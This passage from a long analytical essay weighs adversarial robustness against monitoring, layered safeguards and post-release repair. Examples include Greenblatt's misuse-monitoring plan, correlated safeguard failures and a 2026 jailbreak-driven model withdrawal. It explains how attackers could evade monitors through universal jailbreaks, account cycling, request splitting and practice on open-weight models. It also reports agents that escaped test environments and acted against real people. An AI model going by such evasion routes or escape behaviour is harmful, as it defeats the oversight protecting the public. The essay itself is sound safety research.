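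Raff and colleagues compare an ordinary model with accuracy A to a robust model whose accuracy is lower by z, when a share p of inputs are attacks. They assume every attack fools the ordinary model, and that the robust model is as accurate on attacks as on other inputs. If all errors are equally bad, the two models are equally good when z = pA. For example, if the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to do as well overall. Bunzel found an average accuracy loss of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10. With that loss, a robust model would be better only if attacks made up more than 8% of inputs.

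A successful attack often costs more than an ordinary error, however. An honest customer who gets a loan by mistake may pay it back, while a criminal may already have moved the money abroad. If an attack costs r times as much as an ordinary error, the acceptable loss of accuracy becomes

z = rpA / (1 − p + rp)

With 1% attacks and r = 10, this is 8.7 points, slightly more than robust image models usually lose. With r = 100, it is 48 points. For a catastrophe, r would be enormous, so the formula favors robust models unless another way of stopping the attacks loses less accuracy.

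Raff and colleagues think there is usually a way to protect a system other than making its model more robust. A business can require a credit card to sign up, check a random sample of the model's decisions, or retrain the model often enough that old attacks stop working. In one of their eight case studies, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to fool face recognition at a Chinese government tax office, and obtained $77 million. The office could have made people register in person and given them cryptographic keys, which would have protected it better than a more robust face recognizer.

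Raff and colleagues found robust models most useful when thieves had already stolen a company's data, or when customers received a copy of the model. The antivirus company Cylance had the second problem, because anyone could take its product apart and work out how to get malicious files past it. They also recommend robust models for governments, banks and companies whose models go into other companies' products. They expect attacks on models to become the easiest way to break in once businesses have fixed their other weaknesses.

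### A plan that needs no robust model

The AI safety researcher Aidan O'Gara argued that language models would soon contain enough knowledge to help terrorists make biological weapons, and that a decade of failed defenses gave little reason to expect that models could be made to always refuse such requests. He wanted more people to work on robustness. Greenblatt replied in a long comment, which became Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* in January 2024.

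Greenblatt assumed that the main danger came from small groups without much expertise, who would need the equivalent of many hours of advice. They would have to send the model hundreds or even thousands of queries, and the company would only need to catch one.

In his plan, the company removes dangerous biology from its main model's training data and offers a separate biology model to customers who have proved their identity, for example with a passport. The biology model refuses harmful requests when it recognizes them. Several AI monitors also score each query and answer for signs of weapons work or jailbreaking, and human experts read the most suspicious ones. The company permanently bans anyone who tries either and reports suspected terrorists to the FBI.

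None of these models would have to be more robust than GPT-4 or Claude 2, two leading models of 2023. Greenblatt relied on differences between the monitors, which could have different training data, or see only the query or only the answer. Hiding part of a conversation from a monitor makes the monitor harder to fool but also makes harmful requests harder to recognize.

### How many chances the company gets

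If the company catches each harmful query with probability q, independently of the others, and an attacker needs n queries, the company catches the attacker in time with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. In Greenblatt's example, q is 5% and n is 100, so the company catches the attacker 99.4% of the time even though its monitors miss 19 out of 20 harmful queries. This result depends heavily on how many queries the attacker needs.

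| Harmful queries the attacker needs | Chance of catching the attacker at 5% per query | Chance per query needed to catch the attacker 99.4% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 99.4% |
| 10 | 40% | 40% |
| 30 | 79% | 16% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 5% |

If one answer is enough to do serious harm, the monitors have to be nearly perfect, and the plan requires the robustness it was meant to do without. Greenblatt acknowledged in a footnote that a model might be dangerous within 1 to 30 queries, perhaps by supplying an unusually good idea. He doubted that this would help terrorists much but thought it might be a crux of the disagreement.

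He was less worried about cybercrime. Thousands of people already worked as paid hackers, so he expected AI to do harm mainly by making their labor cheaper. He roughly estimated that keeping the damage below $100 million might only require keeping the number of criminal queries from exceeding 100,000. This estimate fits a chatbot that gives advice better than it fits an agent that does the work itself. In the incident Anthropic investigated, Claude Mythos 5 got malicious software onto 15 systems during a single exercise.

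Human review also has to be affordable. Greenblatt supposed that experts could read the most suspicious 0.1% of queries to the biology model. If one attacker sends 100 queries among a million harmless ones, the experts will read about 1,000 harmless queries and five harmful ones. The 99.4% figure holds only if they recognize a harmful query and get to it in time. An attacker might finish all 100 queries in an afternoon, so Greenblatt suggested suspending users who have many queries waiting for review.

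Identity checks matter because an attacker who could open new accounts freely would lose little when the company closed one. If the monitors had a 5% chance of catching each harmful query, an account would get an average of 19 past them before the company caught one, so the attacker could collect 100 answers with about six accounts. Bans work much better when they apply to the person rather than the account, and they work better still when that person may also go to prison.

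A large number of attackers is a problem even if each will probably fail. If each of 200 independent attackers has a 0.6% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.994²⁰⁰, or about 70%. Greenblatt answered that the company would notice. If the FBI had more than three open investigations into people using its models to build biological weapons, the company would have to close the service or make it much more secure. If the attackers came one at a time, the chance that one would succeed before the company had caught four is about 2.3%. The rule would help much less if they all came in the same week.

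Making the monitors slightly more robust would help a great deal in either case, by the same arithmetic that makes weak monitors look adequate. If the company caught 10% of harmful queries instead of 5%, the chance that at least one of the 200 attackers succeeds would fall from 70% to about 0.5%.

### The monitors are models too

O'Gara liked the plan but pointed out that it still relied on AI monitors, which would make it more expensive or less effective if attackers could fool them. He estimated the cost of having people read every query instead. A ChatGPT subscriber who paid $20 a month might send 300 queries. If a reader needed 15 seconds for each one and earned $10 an hour, reading them all would cost $12.50. A monitor that could safely discard 99% of the queries would reduce this to about 13 cents, but only if attackers couldn't get their own queries discarded.

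Greenblatt replied that the monitors would only need to catch 5% of harmful queries. O'Gara thought Claude 2 could probably do this. He worried more about the future, because attacks might improve and models that accept images are harder to defend. Greenblatt suggested that some monitors could ignore the images and read only the model's answers. O'Gara noted that nobody had publicly built or tested a system like the one Greenblatt described.

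They disagreed more about whether misuse was the best problem to work on than about whether robustness research was useful. O'Gara thought robustness should take up no more than 5% or 10% of safety-focused researchers' work, and had never said it should come first. But he expected the field to grow to perhaps 10,000 people by the end of the decade. A topic that a dozen researchers could reasonably ignore might still deserve funding in a field that large, especially since the most popular topics could not absorb everyone. Greenblatt agreed with nearly all of this, but still believed that most people would do more good by working to prevent misaligned AI systems from taking over.

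A more serious problem for the plan is that the monitors' mistakes may not be independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an attacker has a method that evades the monitors on every query. The company's chance of catching that attacker falls from 99.4% to about 50%, and sending more queries no longer increases the attacker's risk. A universal jailbreak, which works across many harmful requests, could have this effect if it also fooled the monitors. (Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters, to stop universal jailbreaks.)

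Monitors with the same average catch rate can stop very different numbers of attackers. If every query has a 5% chance of being caught, almost no attacker completes 100 queries without being caught. If the monitors catch 10% of the queries from half the attackers and none from the other half, the average is still 5%, but half the attackers succeed. A company therefore needs to know how often its monitors repeatedly miss queries from the same person.

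### Safeguards that fail together

The same reasoning applies to different safeguards that examine one query. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents the usual argument for layers as a multiplication of their failure rates, which is valid only if the layers fail independently. In that case, three layers that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together 0.1% of the time. But if half of each layer's failures have one shared cause, that cause defeats all three layers 5% of the time. They then fail together about fifty times as often as independent layers would, and adding seven more layers with the same weakness would hardly change that.

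*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) extends this problem from misuse to methods for aligning AI. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together in one case in ten billion if their failures were independent, but in one case in ten if their failures always coincided. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques, including training on human feedback and debate, against seven conditions that could make them fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these conditions. Their analysis was theoretical and did not measure how often the techniques would fail.

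They also argue that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails for different reasons. Suppose an existing safeguard fails 10% of the time. Adding a second that fails 5% of the time, but only when the first also fails, leaves a 5% chance that both fail. Adding one that fails 30% of the time, independently of the first, leaves a 3% chance.

For two layers that examine the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relation. If the layers miss an attack with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss it is

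p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the usual product, and the second is the extra risk from the layers failing together. A positive correlation makes the second layer less useful, but the layer still helps if it blocks anything the first one misses.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before it carries them out miss the same ones. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of 560 actions that they should have blocked. Both missed the same action 5.2% of the time, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. Adding the second judge halved the number of misses, whereas independent errors would have cut it by almost 90%.

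Yang also tested a safeguard that doesn't use AI, a list of 174 hand-written rules that flag dangerous patterns in the text of an action. The rules and one of the judges together missed 1.3% of the actions, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. This suggests that a company gains more from adding a different kind of safeguard than from adding another AI judge. But the sample was too small to establish that the errors were independent, and the rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a field they had not been written for. The test also didn't include anyone trying to get around the rules, and an attacker who knew them could write an action that matched none.

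Testing each safeguard alone can be misleading. When Yang added rules about cloud computing, the rule list by itself missed 20% fewer dangerous actions, but the new rules caught nothing that three AI judges working together had missed. Results also depended on whether referring an action to a human counts as catching it. One judge referred 47 of the 560 actions to a human reviewer. It missed 1.4% of the actions if those referrals count as caught and 9.8% if they don't, so its value depends on whether a competent person reviews them.

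*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an older example of systems failing together. In an experiment by the software researchers Knight and Leveson, programmers separately wrote programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would predict, because people with similar training tend to make similar mistakes on the hard parts. Nogueira and colleagues have since found the same pattern in code from twelve AI models. A majority vote among five programs gave less than half the improvement it would have given if their errors had been independent. Other work found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. If so, AI progress could make each monitor better but reduce the benefit of adding a second one.

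Part of the overlap may come from harmful requests that are difficult for any monitor to recognize. Yang attributed between 32% and 62% of the excess joint failures to this difficulty, depending on the measurement method. The share matters because using a greater variety of models might correct a weakness they have in common, but it won't help with a request that doesn't contain enough information to show that it is harmful.

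Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment did include an attacker who adapted to the defenses. They put seven safeguards around a small, weakly aligned language model and attacked them separately and together. One safeguard, another AI model trained to recognize harmful text, reduced one attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, but a different attack got past it 19% of the time. Five of the other six safeguards made no clear difference to the first attack, so seven layers gave little more protection than one or two.

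They also tried to predict how well the seven safeguards would work together from tests of each one alone. Wherever the data allowed a comparison, the prediction was too optimistic. The combined safeguards also refused 83% of harmless test prompts, more than the predicted 60% and too many for any company to accept in a product. However, the experiment could not show that the designs themselves had a common weakness. The safeguards' failures were no more alike than those from two runs of the same attack on the undefended model, and much of the overlap arose because some requests were easier to get answered than others.

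### Misuse that looks harmless

Some misuse doesn't require a jailbreak. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) point out that a phishing email is usually an ordinary email with a link to a malicious page. The model that writes the email doesn't have access to the page, so it couldn't refuse to write phishing emails without refusing to write ordinary ones too. Likewise, most questions a bioterrorist would ask are ordinary questions about biology. Even a perfectly robust model would answer them, because it lacks the context to tell who is asking and why.

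Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that companies and governments should put most defenses against misuse outside the model, where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of malicious websites stop phishing whether a person or an AI wrote the message. They also thought it was much easier to identify misuse afterwards than to prevent it in the model. An investigator can look at everything an account has done, perhaps hundreds of queries, and may be able to link those queries to an attack that has already happened. But they conceded that developers had published too little for anyone to know how well such monitoring worked.

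They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to produce because the content is harmful whatever anyone does with it. Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements for or against either are unhelpful. This seems right, and it fits the evidence on correlated failures, since a safeguard outside the model has different information and so may catch what the model misses.

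The argument about context is also a problem for Greenblatt's plan. If each query looks like ordinary biology, his monitors may have nothing suspicious to flag, however robust they are. Some monitors could read a customer's earlier queries and stated reason for using the service. That would help with one account, but not with a group that splits its questions among several people.

### Models outside the company's control

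Greenblatt's plan does nothing about open-weight models. When people run a model on their own computers, nobody checks their identity, reads their queries or closes their accounts. He answered that developers should not release the weights of a model that makes biological weapons much easier to build, at least until the world has strong defenses against such weapons, or unless other steps in making them remain hard enough. Robust refusals would not solve the problem either, since users can retrain an open-weight model to remove them.

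Letting customers fine-tune a model creates a similar problem on a company's own servers. A customer might teach the model something that the monitors haven't been taught and so can't recognize. Greenblatt suggested allowing fine-tuning of powerful models only under contracts with large companies.

Monitoring also reduces honest users' privacy. Greenblatt thought companies could remove some personal details before review, but that people should generally stop expecting their queries to powerful models to be private. He compared these queries to emails sent to a contractor. The loss of privacy is easier to accept for a specialized biology service than for a general chatbot, where the same measures would expose a vast number of people's questions to catch very few criminals. He recognized that privacy concerns might prevent companies from monitoring their main models for cybercrime this way.

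### Protection that does not depend on the model

In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan extended the argument from companies to society in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't think people can rely on aligning every model or on keeping dangerous ones from those who would misuse them. They want alignment to be only one of many defenses. They think the most neglected defense is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, and they want it to become central.

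*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) describes how layers of protection against biological attacks could include screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring for outbreaks, tracing an attack to its source, and preparing to respond and recover. If an attacker still has to order DNA from a supplier, screening the order can stop the attack whether the advice came from a jailbroken chatbot, an open-weight model or a textbook.

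Such protections are also unlikely to fail for the same reasons as an AI monitor. Suppose a company's monitoring misses 5% of attackers because all its layers share a weakness, and DNA screening independently misses 30%. Even though the screening is far less reliable than the monitoring, only 1.5% of attackers would get past both.

But resilience is expensive and slow to build, and most of the burden falls on people who did not create the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor made this point in 2024 about defenses outside the model, giving the example that everyone now has to doubt whether pictures and videos are real. Kapoor and colleagues propose a research program but have not yet shown that societies can build enough resilience in time. Resilience also works better against some harms than others. A bank can refund a stolen payment and a company can restore files from a backup, but nobody can undo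 the deaths in a pandemic.

### Whether attackers can practice

Within a company's own service, layers of protection can make up for fragile models only if the company catches attackers before they find a reliable method. An attacker who has to experiment on the real system will probably trigger an alarm first. But adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another, so attackers might develop a working method on open-weight models before they query the company's system. The 5% chance of catching each query would then offer little protection, because the attacker would need to send only a few.

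Greenblatt proposed a test that takes this into account. A team of biologists and AI specialists would know the general design of the safeguards and could practice on imitations built from open-weight models. The safeguards would pass if the company had a very high probability of catching any attempt by the team to send about 50 varied harmful queries to the real system. Yang's study had no attacker who adapted, and Alotaibi and Ahmed's attacker could try hundreds of prompts without any risk of a ban, so neither result shows how such a test would turn out. If several skilled teams failed to get past the safeguards, companies could manage this kind of misuse even though people can still fool their models. If a team found one method that worked on every query, the company would need more robust monitors or a safeguard that doesn't depend on AI.

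## 2024 onward: can failures be found and fixed after release?

A company can repair its safeguards after they fail. For decades, software companies have sold programs with flaws and patched the flaws as people reported them. A skeptic can argue that AI systems need no more robustness than other software, as long as developers repair failures quickly enough.

Correction after release is a loop. A model fails, someone notices, and the developer trains a fix and releases it. Until then, the failure goes on doing harm. If it does h of harm a day, and noticing, training and releasing take d, f and r days, the total is about h(d + f + r). Suppose a jailbreak lets criminals steal $10,000 a day, and the company notices after 20 days, trains a fix in five and releases it in two. The criminals get $270,000. Halving the time it takes to train the fix would save $25,000, while halving the time it takes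 to notice would save $100,000. (Together these delays are the retraining delay k from Christiano's regret argument, measured in days instead of decisions.)

The sum is useless if nobody notices the failure, if the fix can't reach the copies people are running, or if most of the harm comes on the first day.

### Learning from one example

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers learn to block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples, instead of trying to build a system that resists every jailbreak. People had broken even strong defenses within hours of their release, so fast repair looked more achievable than a perfect defense.

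The method starts from one successful jailbreak. A language model summarizes the strategy behind it and writes many imitations that ask for other harmful things. The developer uses these imitations, mixed with harmless messages, to update a filter that checks each message before the main model answers it.

The team tested this with six published attack strategies on GPT-4o and two smaller models. One strategy was to write the harmful request in code, and another was to lead the conversation toward a forbidden subject over several messages. The team also tested a variant of each strategy that was not used to train the defense. For example, they might train the filter on requests in a simple letter-shifting cipher and then test it on requests in Morse code.

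The best of the five defenses they compared retrained the filter on 1,000 imitations per strategy. After one example of each strategy, it had reduced the attack success rate by 99.6% on the original strategies and by 93.6% on the variants. The main model refused only slightly more harmless messages. A defense that looked for fixed patterns in the text also did well on the original attacks but much worse on the variants. When the team retrained the filter on the observed jailbreaks alone, about 12% of all attacks succeeded, compared with about 1.3% with the full set of imitations.

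This is good evidence that a repair can cover much more than the attack that prompted it. But the researchers chose the variants in advance, and nobody searched the updated filter for new weaknesses. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know about the method may be able to design attacks around it. They also assumed that the company could recognize harmful answers after sending them, so the study didn't test whether the company would notice failures.

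Good fixes can also come too slowly. If attackers find a new jailbreak strategy every four weeks and the company takes a week to notice and block each one, a working jailbreak will exist about a quarter of the time.

Later researchers have tried to detect new jailbreaks sooner. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that looks for messages unlike those in its training data, without waiting for anyone to report a jailbreak. It detected 96% of unfamiliar attacks, and after a median of two updates it blocked all of them. Existing filters had stopped as few as 12% of attacks that weren't in their training data.

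Commercial use seems to need more human work. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a self-updating filter from the security company Sangfor. Staff confirm each new failure before the filter retrains, because new jailbreaks vary too much for reliable automatic detection. Some failures are ordinary-looking questions, with no jailbreak, about harmful subjects missing from the training data. Sangfor learns of these mainly from its customers.

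Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) report in *Rapid Poison* that Anthropic is among the companies that use rapid response in their products. They also found that attackers can corrupt the retraining, so that the updated filter blocks harmless messages or lets jailbreaks through.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

The most prominent test so far of whether failures can be fixed after release came in June 2026. On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work, and Claude Fable 5 went to the general public. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that Fable 5's filters sent certain requests, including those about cybersecurity and biology, to a different model, Opus 4.8.

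Anthropic had doubled the staff working on these safeguards in the month before launch. Testers inside and outside the company had attacked them for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Even so, the company said publicly that it expected people to find some jailbreaks. It aimed to make them narrow or very hard to develop, and to detect and stop successful attacks quickly. To help with this, it began keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, although it knew customers would dislike the change.

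The US government intervened three days later. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order that arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 and barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

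The order did not explain the security concern in detail, but Anthropic understood it to be about a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit it. When Anthropic tested other models, many weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic complied with the order but objected that if a narrow jailbreak were reason enough to recall a model, almost nobody could release a new one.

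Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government feared hostile actors would get around the safeguards. He also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon and trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. On June 26, the government let a group of US organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on July 1, 19 days after its withdrawal.

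### What the repair cost honest users

The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already found the first version too restrictive. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase.

Fortune (2026) reported that at launch at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5, so at most 5% triggered the filters. The share was higher in some tests. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that about 8% of the tasks run by the testing company Artificial Analysis went to Opus 4.8, mostly science questions, and that another tester, Vals AI, got refusals on nearly every question about biology or cybersecurity. All these figures predate the new filter.

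Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* gives the best measure of how the repair affected performance. On Mercor's own test of software work, Fable 5 solved 54.8% of tasks at the first attempt after its return, about ten points lower than in June. Opus 4.8 solved 45.3%, so Fable 5 had lost about half its lead over the older model. The drop is roughly what would happen if the new filter had sent half the tasks to Opus 4.8, though fewer interruptions could have had the same effect if they spoiled long tasks midway. Scores on professional-services tasks hardly changed, so most people who don't write software probably noticed little difference.

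Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past them will usually reach only harmless material. It made this safety margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and it believes that all the jailbreaks reported by the end of June stayed within or close to the margin. A wide margin protects against attacks that nobody has thought of yet, but it also blocks harmless requests from programmers every day.

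Developers can also correct filters that block harmless questions. Anthropic later consulted experts and retrained Fable 5's biology filter to block far fewer of them. Companies soon learn about false alarms because customers complain, but people who find a useful jailbreak have good reason not to report it.

### What the episode shows

Skeptics can call this a successful correction after release. The fault was narrow, researchers found it within days of the launch, and a tested fix was in use in under three weeks. Anthropic knew of no jailbreak that had led to a harmful result. The government's review probably caused some of the delay, so the technical work alone might have taken less time.

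It was an easy case, though, because the people who found the jailbreak were not criminals, the vulnerabilities were minor, and Anthropic could switch the model off for every user at once. The 99% figure also covers only the technique in Amazon's report, so it is weak evidence about future ones.

Proponents of robustness can reply that a single jailbreak led to one of the world's most capable models being withdrawn from all its users, and that the model was less useful when it returned. If governments keep responding like this, companies won't be able to sell their best models until their safeguards resist jailbreaks. A lack of robustness did limit deployment in June 2026, and most earlier arguments for the thesis had no such example.

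How tightly adversarial robustness limits deployment depends on what governments will tolerate. According to Anthropic, models that stayed on sale could do everything in Amazon's report, some of it without any jailbreak. With a different threshold, the government would have left the same model alone. Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Anthropic's proposal would rate jailbreaks by how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into a real attack, and how hard they are to discover. Amazon's jailbreak would presumably score low on the first criterion.

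Neither side learns much about alignment from this episode. Fable 5 helped users who had asked for help, and nobody accused it of pursuing a goal of its own. Anyone who shares Barak's view that an aligned system obeys only the right people can count the jailbreak as a small alignment failure. But the repair Anthropic describes was a new filter around the model, so the episode doesn't indicate whether a company could discover that a model had learned a bad goal, or remove that goal in three weeks.

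### Failures that nobody reports

Amazon's researchers had a way to make themselves heard, but many people who find jailbreaks don't, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026). They think companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that the weak point is getting the information to them.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic offered researchers a definite way to report jailbreaks. To report those involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, researchers had to be accepted into a program and sign an agreement that could silence them indefinitely, even after a fix. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He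 got only an automated reply. In the earlier sum, d kept growing because the developer had not noticed the failure, even though a researcher had.

Google defends its policy by saying that these problems need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Results from Peng and colleagues support their view that repairs can be quick, but show less clearly how long the repairs will last. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suspect that companies fear lawsuits, because a written record of a danger could help someone prove negligence. After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic opened a channel where anyone can report cybersecurity jailbreaks without signing such an agreement, so outside pressure seems to help.

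Better channels would help only with failures that a person sees. When an agent works alone for hours, a user may not be watching, and the developer has to rely on monitoring. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that monitoring is getting harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties of frontier models that allow overseers to catch undesirable behavior, and found that many are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on tests that the institute runs before companies release their models, so the trend applies to the newest systems.

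This is a serious problem for the skeptics, because developers need evidence at several points to correct a failure. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. A developer who can't investigate an incident may train a fix for the wrong cause. Retraining can also make a fault appear fixed when it isn't. After training on good examples, GPT-4o passed the standard tests but misbehaved again when a prompt resembled code.

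Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities. She wrote after a summer in which agents escaped their test environments and reached real systems, and companies responded mainly by tightening restrictions.

One of these incidents happened at AISI during a cybersecurity test, when agents with internet access went well beyond their task and acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designs them. By October 1 it could resume most of its work. In this case, people found and responded to harmful behavior that no jailbreak had caused, which is closer to an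 alignment failure than anything in the Fable 5 episode. But the fixes changed the agents' surroundings and supervision, so they would not help with a similar agent running elsewhere with open internet access.

### Models that nobody can recall

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because the model ran on computers that it or its partners controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot withdraw the model. It can release a corrected version, but people can keep the old one, and those with criminal plans are the most likely to do so. For open-weight models, r in the sum therefore has no upper limit.

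Open-weight models also limit how long fixes to closed models can protect the public. AISI found that recent open-weight models perform about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. A company that repairs its filters in three weeks therefore protects the public from a given level of hacking ability for perhaps half a year, after which attackers can download a similar model and run it without a filter. That delay is useful if defenders spend it fixing vulnerable software, but it helps less against biological weapons, where defenses can take years to build.

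Anthropic's main argument against the recall was that other models could already do what the jailbroken Fable 5 did. If that is true, the jailbreak added little danger, but it also means that the repair made the model less useful to programmers for only a small gain in safety.

### Harm that is faster than the repair

Like Christiano's regret argument, rapid response depends on low stakes. Peng and colleagues warn that it may not be enough by itself where one harmful answer can do great damage.

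Developers can shorten the harmful period by stopping a model before they know how to fix it. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a system to do this across its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also does so if it breaks down itself. Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, mentions an earlier case in which an alert did not lead to the expected stop.

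The 35 seconds begin when someone decides to act, and reaching that decision can take much longer. According to TechSpot, OpenAI's targets from August were to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and to pause the activity if nobody could dismiss the alert as a false alarm within another 30. If each stage takes its full time, the agent runs for an hour and 35 seconds after detection. The halt accounts for only 1% of that, so a faster switch can't make up for delays in the earlier stages. An agent that takes one action a second would take about 3,600 actions before the halt began. OpenAI may have improved on those targets since then.

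Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power, roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to produce their output, according to the same report. A company under commercial pressure might be tempted to monitor less. The system covers research jobs, so it would not stop a copy of a model running on someone else's machines.

An emergency stop can't undo harm that has already happened, such as an agent sending a stranger the design of a weapon. For harms like that, developers have to prevent the first failure, which takes either a robust model or a barrier that works even if the model isn't robust.

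Correction can therefore replace robustness only to the extent that people discover serious failures in time to act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would publish the frequency and severity of jailbreaks for each model, and how long each developer took to fix them. These figures would cover only the failures that developers hear about. To estimate how many they miss, a company could have a trusted team cause harmless failures without warning the people who run the monitors, and count how many those people catch.

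## 2023 to 2026: does slow progress make robustness a poor investment?

Filters, monitors and repairs take money and researchers' time that could go to other safety work, so someone who agrees that robustness matters can still object to working on it. Thousands of researchers have studied adversarial examples for more than a decade and have made little progress, even against small changes to images. One more researcher will probably add very little, and would do more good on a problem that few people have tried.

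This argument applies a common rule for choosing what to fund, which compares problems by importance, neglectedness (how little work they already get) and tractability (how much progress more work would bring). In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Adam Gleave and his co-author rated robustness as having "low neglectedness" and low to medium tractability, but they considered fault-tolerant alignment methods highly neglected and plausibly tractable.

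Suppose that progress grows with the logarithm of the resources R already spent on a problem, so that every doubling of R brings the same amount of progress. Let T stand for tractability and V for the value of a unit of progress. The total value is then VT log R, and an extra dollar adds

VT / R

If robustness has 20 times the resources of fault-tolerant methods and is half as tractable, progress on robustness has to be worth 40 times as much for an extra dollar to do the same good.

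Defenders of robustness research can dispute both T and R. Past failures are good evidence about T only if future work resembles past work. R may be much smaller than it looks, because most early papers were about pixel changes and may not help much in protecting a chatbot. In a forum debate about misuse, one participant thought progress on images had been extraordinarily slow but had come to think language models were much more tractable.

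### Harder to define, solve and measure

*Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite view of language models, arguing that the move from image classifiers to language models made the problem harder in three ways.

The problem is harder to define for chatbots than for image classifiers because, as Carlini also argued in his talk, nobody has a formula for recognizing a harmful answer. Even people struggle to judge whether a set of bomb-making instructions would work. Researchers also limited how much an image attacker could change the pixels, but they usually let someone attacking a chatbot write anything.

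Strong attacks are also harder to find automatically for text than for images. For images, an algorithm finds them more reliably than any person, so defenders can train against something close to the worst case. For text, people still outperform the algorithms, so defenders train mostly on attacks that somebody has already found.

Robustness is also harder to measure, since researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. The judge makes mistakes, and attackers may be able to fool it. A defense that filters answers with a similar model can get a nearly perfect score because it misses the same harmful answers as the judge. Companies also update their models without announcing it, which makes results hard to reproduce.

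SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) supports that last complaint. It reports that a model can respond differently to the same biology questions on different days. Most models' scores stayed flat between early October and early November 2026, but the share of harmless questions that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%.

Rando and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that jailbreaks might be easier to prevent than image attacks, since the model only has to avoid certain outputs rather than get every input right. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless questions. They accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but think the improvement is mostly in average-case performance, with little change in the worst case.

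They want scientific work to focus on narrow, formal problems, and they see value in demonstrating attacks on real products when the potential harm is clear. They do not advise researchers to leave the field. Their paper is a stronger argument against how researchers have studied robustness than against funding it.

### Twelve broken defenses

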